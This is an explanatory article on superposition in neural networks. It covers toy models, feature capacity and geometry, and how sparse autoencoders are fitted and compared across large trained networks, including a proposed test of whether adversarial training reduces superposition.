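# Using sparse autoencoders to test whether toy-model findings hold in large trained networks

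## Superposition, toy models and sparse autoencoders

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or a picture containing a floppy ear. Researchers understand superposition best in toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data whose true features the researchers chose. The true features of a large trained network are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and test whether the toy-model findings hold in the large network too. How much this test can show depends on how toy models and SAEs work.

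### Features as directions

A layer turns each input into a list of m numbers, its activations, where m is the layer's width. This list can be treated as a vector, an arrow from the origin in m-dimensional space. Much of the work on explaining networks from the inside rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has its own direction in this space. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". The hypothesis is an assumption and probably doesn't hold for everything a network represents. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues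 (2026) list exceptions such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

An m-dimensional space can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If there are m or fewer features, each can have its own direction perpendicular to the others, and projecting the activation vector onto that direction gives only that feature's value. If there are more than m features, some directions must overlap, so projecting onto one of them also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present. This false signal is called interference.

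More than m features can be stored if few are present at once, and the smallest possible case shows why. Shi and colleagues take two features, each either 0 or 1 and each present independently with probability p, and store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is positive, it is read as the value of the first feature; if h is negative, −h is read as the value of the second. The readout fails only when both features are present, because they then cancel to zero. At p = 0.05, that happens on one input in 400, and the expected squared error over the two features is 2p², or 0.005. Storing only the first feature and always guessing 0 for the second gives an expected squared error of p, or 0.05, which is ten times as large. Storing both features gives the lower error whenever p is below one half.

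The result in this example depends on a nonlinear readout, which sets negative values to zero. The best linear readout of the same number reproduces only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

The example also fits the stricter definition of superposition that the survey takes from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). A set of features is in superposition if every direction in it overlaps at least one other, and if a single decoder (any rule for getting from activations back to feature values) recovers each feature to within a stated tolerance. The second condition is needed because features can overlap without being recoverable. When three directions lie at 120 degrees to one another in a plane and all three features are equally active, the vectors sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features present. Average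 recovery is still good if such collisions are rare, but the layer cannot usably store all three features if they are common.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted a network in which superposition, if it occurred, would be visible in the weights. Their data are lists of n numbers, each number standing for one feature. A feature's value is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network has to squeeze the n values through a layer of m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and rebuild them:

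h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, b is a list of adjustable offsets (biases), and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Written out for one feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ).

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. All the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ sit in the n-by-n matrix WᵀW, so anyone can inspect them once training is over. Training minimises a squared error in which each feature counts according to its importance Iᵢ, a weight that the experimenter sets:

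L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The first experiments used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense (present on every input), the network represented the five most important at right angles to one another and dropped the other fifteen. As sparsity rose, it stored more features, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. The less important features shared dimensions first, initially in opposed pairs like the f₁ − f₂ example, and the most important kept their own dimensions longest. A version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

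Without the ReLU, the network keeps the top five features at every level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues explain that representing another feature lowers the error on that feature but causes interference that raises the error on others. In a linear network, the added error always cancels the gain once the dimensions run out. The ReLU changes this balance by removing negative interference. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved a version of this. Their network has no bias, treats all features as equally important and replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. Perpendicular directions, or a linear network of any kind, can reduce the loss by an amount proportional to p·m, where p is again the probability that a feature is present. Overlapping directions with the cube can reduce it by an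 amount proportional to p·m³, provided that there are more than m³ features and p is below roughly 1/m³. Features must therefore be much sparser than in most of the toy experiments, but the proof shows that the effect is not an accident of training.

So a feature can end up in one of three ways: with a dimension of its own, sharing dimensions, or dropped. The length of wᵢ shows whether the network represents the feature at all (near 1 if it does, near 0 if not), and the overlaps show whether it shares. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put both into a single number, the feature's capacity:

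Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. Capacity is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others, falls towards 0 as its overlap with other features grows, and counts as 0 for a dropped feature. Elhage and colleagues had earlier called the same quantity dimensionality. It behaves like a fraction of a dimension because the capacities of all features sum to at most m.

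Total capacity is therefore fixed, and Scherlis and colleagues work out how training should divide it among features. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even at Cᵢ = 1, and none if it would reduce the loss by less even at Cᵢ = 0. In the model that they solve exactly, sharing also requires the features' values to have a kurtosis above 3, the figure for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare large values, so it is high for a feature that is nearly always zero. Below that threshold, the m most important features each get a full dimension and the rest get none. The exact threshold is specific to their model, which computes a weighted sum of squares instead of rebuilding its input. But two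 rather different toy models produce the same three outcomes (a full dimension, a shared one or none), which is some reason to think that the pattern is not peculiar to one architecture.

### Five features in two dimensions

The best-known toy result has n = 5 features and m = 2 hidden dimensions, with equal importance and each feature present on 5 per cent of inputs. The five feature directions form a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues report that training often gets stuck when there are only two hidden dimensions, so they fitted each network several times and kept the fit with the lowest loss.

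Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring corners are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, each overlaps its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.309 and the other two by cos 144° = −0.809. The squares of one feature's overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so its capacity is 1/2.5, or 2/5. The five features have a total capacity of 2, the maximum possible in two dimensions.

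Now suppose that only the first feature is present, with value 1. The table gives the readout for all five.

| Feature | Readout before ReLU | Output with no bias | Output with a bias of −0.309 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (present) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.691 |
| 2 (neighbour) | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 3 (far corner) | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (far corner) | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (neighbour) | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |

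The large overlaps are harmless because they are negative, so the ReLU removes them. The small positive overlaps cause errors unless a negative bias pushes them below zero, where the ReLU removes them too. The bias also subtracts the same amount from the true signal. The network can compensate by lengthening its directions, but a weakly present feature may still fall below the cut-off and be lost.

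We can calculate how far training goes along this trade-off. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss when exactly one feature is present at a time. For the pentagon, the loss is lowest at a length of about 1.17 and a bias of about −0.28. At those values, a feature at full strength leaks about 0.14 into each neighbour, compared with 0.42 without the bias, and a feature below two thirds of full strength leaks nothing. Training leaves this small amount of interference because removing it would mean losing more faint signals.

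Chen and colleagues also prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of this loss, where its slope is zero and training can stop or slow down. With six features in two dimensions, a pentagon that drops the sixth feature has a loss of 0.069, and a hexagon that keeps all six has a loss of 0.048. Training tends to move from arrangements like the pentagon to ones like the hexagon, so whether a model drops a feature or stores it in dimensions shared with other features can depend on both the data and when training stops.

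The pentagon also depends on the features being alike. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made that feature rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposed pairs and the model stopped representing it. They think there is a good chance that the tidy shapes are at least partly a quirk of the toy model, and they expect superposition to carry over to real networks more readily than its geometry.

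### Polysemantic neurons are a different thing

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer, and researchers call it polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated properties. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such neurons, since five directions in a plane cannot all line up with two axes. However, polysemantic neurons do not establish superposition, because they can also occur without it.

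If two features in two dimensions each lie along their own axis, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons become polysemantic. But there is still no superposition, because the two directions remain perpendicular and the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers the original arrangement. Shi and colleagues describe polysemanticity as a property of the coordinate system, while the overlaps between directions stay the same under any rotation. In the toy model above, rotating every direction in the hidden layer leaves WᵀW and the network's outputs unchanged, so the individual hidden coordinates have no inherent meaning.

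Rotation is not the only way a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) consider a network with one on-off neuron and four equally likely features that never occur together, each followed by a different next word. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training to reduce the loss would therefore favor the polysemantic neuron, even though a single on-off neuron has no overlapping directions in which to store features. So measuring superposition requires finding the feature directions rather than counting polysemantic neurons.

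### How a sparse autoencoder estimates the directions

If a layer holds many sparse features along overlapping directions, recovering them means turning a short vector into a much longer one. This is impossible in general, because infinitely many long vectors would fit, but it becomes possible when only a few entries of the long vector are nonzero. Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades, as compressed sensing when the directions are known and as dictionary learning or sparse coding when they must also be found.

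A sparse autoencoder is a cheap, approximate way of doing the second. It takes the activation vector h of the network under study and passes it through two steps:

z = ReLU(Uh + a)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first step, the encoder, produces a long list z with many more entries than h. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of the columns of D. Each entry of z, together with its column, is a latent, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. U, D and the offsets a and c are all adjustable, and training minimises

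‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

over a large sample of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents (ReLU keeps every zᵢ at zero or above), and λ sets how much it counts. The columns of D have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by making z tiny and D huge. Later variants, such as TopK, enforce sparsity in other ways.

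The encoder has the same form as the toy model's readout, a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU, because it is meant to do the same job. It should identify the active features in a vector that represents more features than it has dimensions, and filter out the interference between them. If this works, each column of D matches one feature direction wᵢ, and zᵢ matches that feature's value.

The pentagon shows most clearly what the sparsity penalty contributes. Four latents, pointing both ways along the two axes, can rebuild any vector in the plane perfectly, yet at most one of them can be a feature direction, and none need be. When one feature is present at full strength, their total activity averages 1.26 across the five features. A dictionary of the five true directions can rebuild these vectors with one active latent and a total activity of 1. Reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish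 the two dictionaries, but the sparsity penalty favours the true one. The method therefore depends heavily on the features being sparse, and a good reconstruction does not prove that the autoencoder has found the network's features.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were among the first to apply sparse autoencoders to a language model. They chose the method partly because they had tried to train networks without superposition, by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, and the neurons had stayed polysemantic. They preferred sparse autoencoders to stronger dictionary-learning algorithms because autoencoders scale to very large samples, and because an algorithm more powerful than the network's own layers might find features that the network itself cannot use. They studied a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with a single layer and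 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). They fitted autoencoders to 8 billion of its activation vectors and argued that the typical latent was interpretable and that several latents were functionally specific units matching no single neuron. The network was tiny compared with deployed models, so the result showed that the method could work on language but not what it would find at scale.

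Bricken and colleagues called these units features. The more cautious word latent has since gained ground, and it is better here because whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the network is the question being tested. In the toy model, researchers can read W directly, so they can count its columns, measure their overlaps, and check an autoencoder's directions against the true ones. A trained network has no such matrix. Its features and their number are unknown, and the size of the dictionary does not help, because the researcher picks it before training. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple score that would show whether an autoencoder was working, as test error does for an ordinary network, and found nothing satisfactory. They fitted dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents to the same 512 neurons, and researchers cannot tell from the layer's weights which size comes closest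 to the number of features.

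## Turning a toy-model result into a test on a trained network

Elhage and colleagues could not read feature directions off a large network, so they judged their toy model against what researchers had already seen in real ones. The model agreed with observations that some neurons in a layer are polysemantic while others are not, and that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. But polysemantic neurons also occur without superposition, so a network could show both patterns without behaving like the toy model. A proper test needs a prediction that would be false if the toy-model finding did not hold in the trained network.

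Most toy-model findings are about how changing one thing affects W. To test such a finding in a trained network, researchers must make the same change and estimate its effect without seeing W. The first requirement alone rules out many tests. For example, an experimenter can set how sparse the features are in a toy model, but not in a million photographs whose features are unknown.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, ran into this problem when they studied robustness, a network's resistance to inputs altered slightly to cause errors. In toy models they could change the amount of superposition and measure robustness, or do the reverse. In a real image classifier they could only change robustness, through adversarial training (training on such altered inputs), and measure superposition. Adversarial training is therefore a good test case,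 because researchers can apply it to both toy models and trained networks.

### What stands in for the weights

Without W, researchers have to estimate the effect using a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of one they can't observe. Gorton and Lewis use the SAE's reconstruction error as a proxy for the number of features, holding the number of active latents fixed. They reason that a layer with more superposition has more features for the SAE to model and more of them active on each input. Denser superposition also makes the SAE either activate latents for absent features or miss faint ones.

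*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) instead uses effective features (F). F is the exponential of the entropy of the latents' shares of total activation. It equals the number of latents if all the shares are equal, and it is lower if a few latents dominate.

The table translates four toy findings in this way.

| Toy finding | Quantity observed in the toy model | Stand-in in a trained network | What else could move the stand-in |
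|---|---|---|---|
| Feature count: the sparser the features, the more of them fit into each dimension | Sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions, divided by m | SAE error at fixed L0, or F divided by the layer's width | Dictionary size; strength of the sparsity penalty; choice of inputs; a badly trained SAE |
| Geometric shapes: equal, independent features form pentagons and other regular figures | Overlaps in WᵀW; capacities that cluster at fractions such as 1/2 and 2/5 | Angles between latent directions | Feature splitting, which adds overlapping latents; features that tend to occur together |
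| Dropping of rare features: the pentagon loses a feature about 2.5 times rarer than the other four | Length of wᵢ, which falls to 0 | No latent and no successful probe (a decoder trained to predict one named property) for a rare property | Too few examples of the property; too small a dictionary; feature absorption; too weak a probe |
| Pruning: adversarial training lowers the number of features per dimension | The same sum as for feature count, compared between two toy models trained on equally sparse data | Difference in SAE error or in F between a robust and a standard network | Anything that moves the feature count, if it differs between the two networks; a change in how often each feature is active |

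The last column matters most, because a stand-in can change while the network's features stay the same. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for scientists, which splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing F only between networks analysed with identical SAE settings. This removes the most obvious distortion, though the same settings may still suit one network better than the other.

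Shi and colleagues point out that a low score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent. For example, a linear probe can score low on the two features stored as f₁ − f₂ because only a nonlinear readout recovers them well.

### Four outcomes that one count confuses

In the toy model, pruning means that the length of a feature's column in W falls to zero. In a trained network, researchers usually have only a total for each layer, and four different changes can lie behind it:

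- A direction disappears. The standard network represents some property, such as a fine fur texture, and the robust network no longer does.
- Two features merge. The network stores one direction for both and can no longer tell them apart.
- A feature is active more rarely. Its direction is still there, but fewer inputs activate it.
- A new feature replaces an old one. The network stops representing one property and starts representing another.

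Only the disappearance of a direction is pruning in the ordinary sense. Merging removes the distinction between two features, a feature can become active less often without any loss, and replacement removes one feature and adds another.

Elhage and colleagues found that when two features a and b are correlated and a toy model has room for only one, the model merges them by storing (a + b)/√2 and discarding (a − b)/√2. They trained models on six features in three pairs, where the two members of a pair were always present together. All six features kept their own directions when each pair appeared on fewer than about 5 per cent of inputs. As the pairs became more frequent, the features within them merged, one pair after another, and all three pairs had merged by the time each appeared on about 25 per cent of inputs.

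Even in the toy model, the count is the same whether two features merge or one of them disappears. The squared column lengths are 1 and 0 if one disappears and 1/2 each if they merge, so the sum is 1 either way. Only the individual columns show which has happened.

F has the same weakness. Suppose ten latents share a layer's activation equally, so that F is 10. If one disappears, F falls to 9. If two merge into a latent that carries both shares, F falls to 8.7. But F also falls to 8.7 if two features become a tenth as active as before, even though every direction is still in place. And if a new feature replaces an old one at the same level of activity, F stays at 10, although the network has lost a feature.

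Bereska and colleagues want to know whether a robust network adds defensive variants of existing features or swaps vulnerable features for robust ones. To find out, researchers have to follow individual features from a non-robust network to a robust one. Bereska and colleagues suggest doing this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on both networks.

### How strong a claim each finding needs

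Finding a latent that responds to French text is not the same as showing that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, shown here for the feature "this text is in French":

1. Representation: some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them.
2. Accessibility: a decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance.
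3. Identification: the researcher has recovered the feature's own direction, up to its sign and scale.
4. Functional substitution: the network behaves as before when a reconstruction takes the place of the real activations.
5. Causal use: removing or strengthening the feature changes the network's behaviour through the pathway that the researcher claims.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: an explanation of the computation in terms of features correctly predicts the effects of changes that played no part in building it.

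Evidence that a neuron detects a feature doesn't automatically show that the neuron affects the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on the Pythia language models, in which single neurons detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. So in the larger model, good detection is weak evidence that the neuron matters much to behaviour.

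Testing the four findings in the table requires different levels. Geometric shapes require identification, because a claim about angles is a claim about the directions themselves. A feature count requires accessibility for every feature it includes. In practice it also requires identification, because the number of latents can stand in for the number of features only if each latent matches exactly one feature.

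If a network drops a rare feature, it doesn't represent that feature at all. Nobody can try every possible decoder, so an experiment can only show that the feature is inaccessible to decoders of a stated kind. This is weaker than the toy-model result, where a column of W with length zero means that the feature isn't represented.

To show that adversarial training prunes a feature, researchers must show that the feature is accessible in the standard network and that the same feature is not accessible in the robust one. They must also identify features in both networks to tell whether the feature disappeared, merged with another or was replaced. None of this requires evidence that the network uses the feature causally. Such evidence is needed to support the usual explanation for pruning, which is that attackers exploit interference between features. Researchers would have to change the features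 and measure the effect on attacks.

### Assumptions that have to carry over

An SAE produces latents and a reconstruction whether or not the trained network resembles the toy model. So it is worth asking, for each of the toy model's assumptions, how the test would be affected if that assumption were false in the trained network.

The toy model gives each feature one direction and one strength. If a trained network instead represents a property along a curve, an SAE will cover the curve with several latents. Counting latents then overstates the number of features, and a network whose curve has a different shape may seem to have gained or lost features.

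The basic toy experiments also draw every feature independently, but real features such as fur and ears tend to appear in the same photographs. Elhage and colleagues found that the toy model gives correlated features perpendicular directions if it can, and places them side by side if it can't. It tends to place features that never occur together in opposite directions. The toy model therefore doesn't predict regular pentagons in a real network, and failing to find them is only weak evidence against it.

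Correlated features also create a sampling problem. In one toy model with 20 features and 10 dimensions, the features came in two sets of ten, and all the members of a set appeared together. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so researchers who sampled inputs from only one set would have seen almost no superposition, even though the layer held twice as many features as dimensions. The inputs used to fit and measure an SAE should therefore cover everything the network normally handles.

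If the features are not sparse, the toy model predicts no superposition, which leaves adversarial training nothing to reduce. Bereska and colleagues seem to have found such a case in small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. As they reduced the number of dimensions in the networks, F never rose clearly above that number, and performance eventually collapsed. They think this is probably because these tasks keep most features active on most inputs. In a network like this, an unchanged count after adversarial training would not be evidence against the toy finding.

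The toy model's loss also rewards it for rebuilding every feature. An image classifier only has to get the label right, so it may drop a feature that doesn't help with the labels, even if there is plenty of room. To attribute a missing feature to its rarity, researchers need to compare it with a more common feature that is about equally useful. Superposition does not depend on the reconstruction task, however. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, superposition appeared once the features were sparse enough, although the data were still artificial.

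The toy model has only one hidden layer, so a feature missing from that layer is missing from the whole model. A deep network can compute a feature in a later layer or spread it over several. If a feature disappears from one layer after adversarial training, the network may still represent it elsewhere, so researchers need to check the other layers before concluding that training pruned it.

### A prediction that could fail

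Bereska and colleagues state the toy model's prediction in its most general form, that adversarial training reduces superposition under all conditions. A single clear exception would refute it. A narrower version needs its settings fixed in advance, and most of the settings below follow Gorton and Lewis.

The networks are five pairs of ResNet-18s, image classifiers with 18 layers and roughly 12 million parameters each, trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The two networks in a pair share a seed (the number that fixes the random starting weights), and each pair has a different seed. One network in each pair trains on ordinary images, and the other trains on images altered by a distance of up to 3, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values.

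The researcher measures F at the output of the last of each network's four residual stages, which are large blocks of layers. After rescaling both networks' activations to the same mean and spread, the researcher fits three TopK autoencoders to each network, using different seeds. Each autoencoder has 32 active latents per image position and a dictionary eight times the layer's width. The researcher computes F on the same unaltered test images for both networks and averages it over each network's three autoencoders.

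The number of pairs matters because F will vary between seeds. If adversarial training had no effect on F, all five robust networks would have a lower F than their counterparts by chance one time in 32. With three pairs, the same as the number of seeds Bereska and colleagues used in some of their experiments, that would happen one time in eight. Choosing the best of the four stages after seeing the results could also raise the risk with five pairs to as much as one in eight, so the choice of layer has to come first.

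The prediction is that F is lower in the robust network in all five pairs. It is false if F is equal or higher in any pair.

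## Fitting sparse autoencoders to large networks

The test on the ResNet-18s fixes one layer, one kind of autoencoder, 32 active latents and three SAE seeds per network. Any of these settings can change the measured result, some even if the two networks have identical features. The settings that show a single network's features most clearly are therefore not always the best for comparing two networks.

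### Layer, site and data

In a transformer, researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They can also take them from the output of a layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens, or from its MLP, the block that contains the layer's neurons.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP, so the SAE needs less compute, and features spread over several layers should be less of a problem there. They expected the middle of the network to hold the most interesting abstract features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose a layer five sixths of the way through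 GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. They wanted a layer near the end that still held many features and had not yet specialised in predicting the next token.

Both choices are reasonable, but results from different depths are not comparable. In *Less is Enough* (2026), SAEs at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B had a higher final loss than SAEs at layers 16 and 24. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) fitted SAEs to all three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. The SAEs left about the same share of the variance unexplained at each site, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than doing so at the other two sites. A comparison should therefore use the same layer and site in both networks.

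The SAEs being compared also have to be trained on the same inputs. McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs for ordinary Gemma models on text like the models' own training data. For the chat versions, they started from those SAEs and continued training on the chat models' answers to real user prompts. This is a sensible way to describe each model, but it would undermine a comparison, because the two sets of SAEs were trained on different data and the second set started with the first set's directions. For the same reason, the SAEs for a robust and a standard classifier should both be trained on the same unaltered photographs, even though the robust classifier was trained on altered ones.

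Researchers need far less data to study an SAE's reconstruction error than to follow its individual latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data from 5 million to 500 million tokens on three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to its level at 500 million. The latents needed much more data to stabilise. On Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of the latents fitted to 5 million tokens closely matched a latent of the 500-million-token SAE, rising to 29 per cent at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues also found that random samples generally gave better reconstruction than samples picked for diversity. Random sampling also suits a comparison better, because picking for diversity over-represents rare inputs.

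### Normalisation

Two networks can represent the same features in the same arrangement but have activations of different sizes. McDougall and colleagues found that activation sizes varied by several orders of magnitude even between layers and sites of one model. For an SAE with an L1 penalty (on the sum of latent activities), changing the size of the activations is equivalent to changing the strength of the penalty.

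To see why, suppose that the activations have mean zero, so that the decoder needs no offset and rebuilds h as Dz. Now multiply every activation by a constant c. The same dictionary rebuilds ch by multiplying every latent's activity by c, and the loss becomes

‖ch − cDz‖² + λ Σᵢ czᵢ = c² ( ‖h − Dz‖² + (λ/c) Σᵢ zᵢ ).

The factor c² in front does not affect which dictionary is best, so the fit is the same as for the original activations with a penalty of λ/c. If one network's activations are twice as large as the other's, a penalty of 0.1 on the larger activations acts like a penalty of 0.05 on the smaller ones.

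This can change the number of latents. Take a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others and whose strength on some input is x. The best activity for its latent minimises (x − z)² + λz, which gives z = x − λ/2, or zero if x is below λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.05, so a feature whose strength peaks at 0.04 gets no latent. In a network with the same features at twice the scale, its strength peaks at 0.08, so it gets one. A researcher who compared the two counts would report an extra feature, although the networks differ only in scale.

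The effect on L0 can be large. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports an L0 of 8.7 at λ = 10, 33 at λ = 5 and 82 at λ = 2 for autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. So if a second network were an exact copy with activations twice as large, the same penalty of 10 would give it almost four times as many active latents.

The remedy is to divide each network's activations by a single constant. Anthropic's researchers choose the constant so that the average length of an activation vector is the square root of its number of dimensions, while McDougall and colleagues set the average squared length to 1. A value of λ can be interpreted only if the scaling convention is known. Subtracting the mean first also helps. If a fixed vector makes up three quarters of one network's average squared length, the part that varies between inputs is half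 as large after scaling as in a network with no such vector, so the penalty on it is in effect twice as strong. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), a study of the small Pythia-70M language model, takes both the mean and the scale from about a million activations held out before training.

Gao and colleagues scale each activation vector separately to length 1. This changes more than the overall scale, because a latent's activity then depends on what else is in the input. A feature present alone at strength 1 keeps that strength, but it drops to 0.71 if a second, perpendicular feature of equal strength is also present.

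The other convention, standardising each dimension separately, changes the angles between feature directions. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If activations vary twice as much along the second axis as along the first, dividing each axis by its spread turns these directions into (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The cosine between them is now 0.6, so the features appear to interfere although they did not before. Two networks with different spreads along their axes will be distorted differently, so this method is unsuitable for any claim about angles or overlap.

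### The main SAE variants

All the common variants compute a score for each latent, t = Uh + a, and rebuild the activation from the dictionary. They differ in how they turn scores into activities and in what they penalise. The formulas for JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka follow the survey by Shi and colleagues.

| Variant | Activation rule | Loss | Effect of multiplying activations by c |
|---|---|---|---|
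| L1 | zᵢ = ReLU(tᵢ) | ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ | λ acts like λ/c |
| TopK | Keep the k largest scores on each input and set the rest to zero | ‖h − ĥ‖² | None on the best fit |
| BatchTopK | Keep the B·k largest scores across a batch of B inputs | ‖h − ĥ‖² | None on the best fit |
| JumpReLU | zᵢ = tᵢ if tᵢ exceeds a learned threshold θᵢ, otherwise 0 | ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active latents) | λ acts like λ/c² |
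| Matryoshka | Usually that of BatchTopK | Sum of ‖h − ĥₘ‖² over several sizes m, where ĥₘ uses only the first m latents | As for the rule it uses |

The L1 penalty is the oldest of these and the least suitable for comparing feature counts. It subtracts about λ/2 from every true signal, an effect called shrinkage, which reduces weak latents proportionally more than strong ones. If two latents have activities of 1 and 0.1, their effective feature count, F, is 1.36. With λ = 0.1, shrinkage reduces the activities to 0.95 and 0.05, and F falls to 1.22 even though the network has not changed. The Gated SAE, a variant that decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, was an early attempt to remove this bias.

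TopK avoids the problem by having no penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it gave lower error than the L1 variant at the same L0, and that the gap grew with dictionary size. Researchers at Anthropic repeated the comparison and found a clear benefit from both TopK and Gated SAEs, which performed about equally well. TopK's weakness is that every input gets the same number of latents, k, so a photograph of a clear sky gets as many as one of a crowded street. BatchTopK lets the number vary between inputs and holds only the average at k. Outside training, it replaces the ranking with an estimated threshold, so the average on new data can differ from k.

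JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary from input to input. This number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training, and researchers substitute an approximate one. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for a widely used SAE library, says this variant may be trickier to train. McDougall and colleagues consider it slightly better than the alternatives. To reach a chosen L0, they replace the sparsity penalty with λ(2/L*)(L − L*)², where L is the number of active latents and L* is the target. They also penalise latents that are active very often, which can eliminate every latent active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. This may help interpretation, but it would hide a real difference between two networks if one had more features that are active this often.

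Matryoshka training makes the first few latents reconstruct the activation on their own, which keeps general latents from becoming specialized. It reduces feature absorption, but on Gemma 2 2B it lowers explained variance by about two percentage points.

TopK helps in the ResNet-18 test because scale does not affect the best fit and L0 is the same in both networks by construction. The drawback is that L0 can no longer show a difference between the networks, so any difference has to appear in the error or in how activity is shared among latents.

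### Dictionary size, sparsity and error

More latents and more active latents both reduce the error. Gao and colleagues measured how the two combine by fitting many TopK SAEs to GPT-4. With n latents, of which k are active, the error is roughly

L(n, k) = 0.61 · k^0.26 · n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^(−0.085),

where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when k is larger. The second does not depend on n at all, so it is a floor that no dictionary size removes. Putting numbers into the formula gives these errors:

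| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The formula holds only when k is small compared with the layer's width, because rebuilding the activation becomes trivial as k approaches that width. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with a floor of about 0.19. Both floors are extrapolations beyond the fitted dictionaries.

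Nobody knows exactly what the floor consists of. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of it is unstructured noise, and a control experiment supports this. Error fell only as n^−0.04 on random vectors, compared with n^−0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small, a language model of about 120 million parameters. Such noise is a problem for researchers who use SAE error as a proxy for superposition. If two networks differ only in how noisy their activations are, the noisier one will have higher error at every dictionary size, and they will mistake the noise for extra features.

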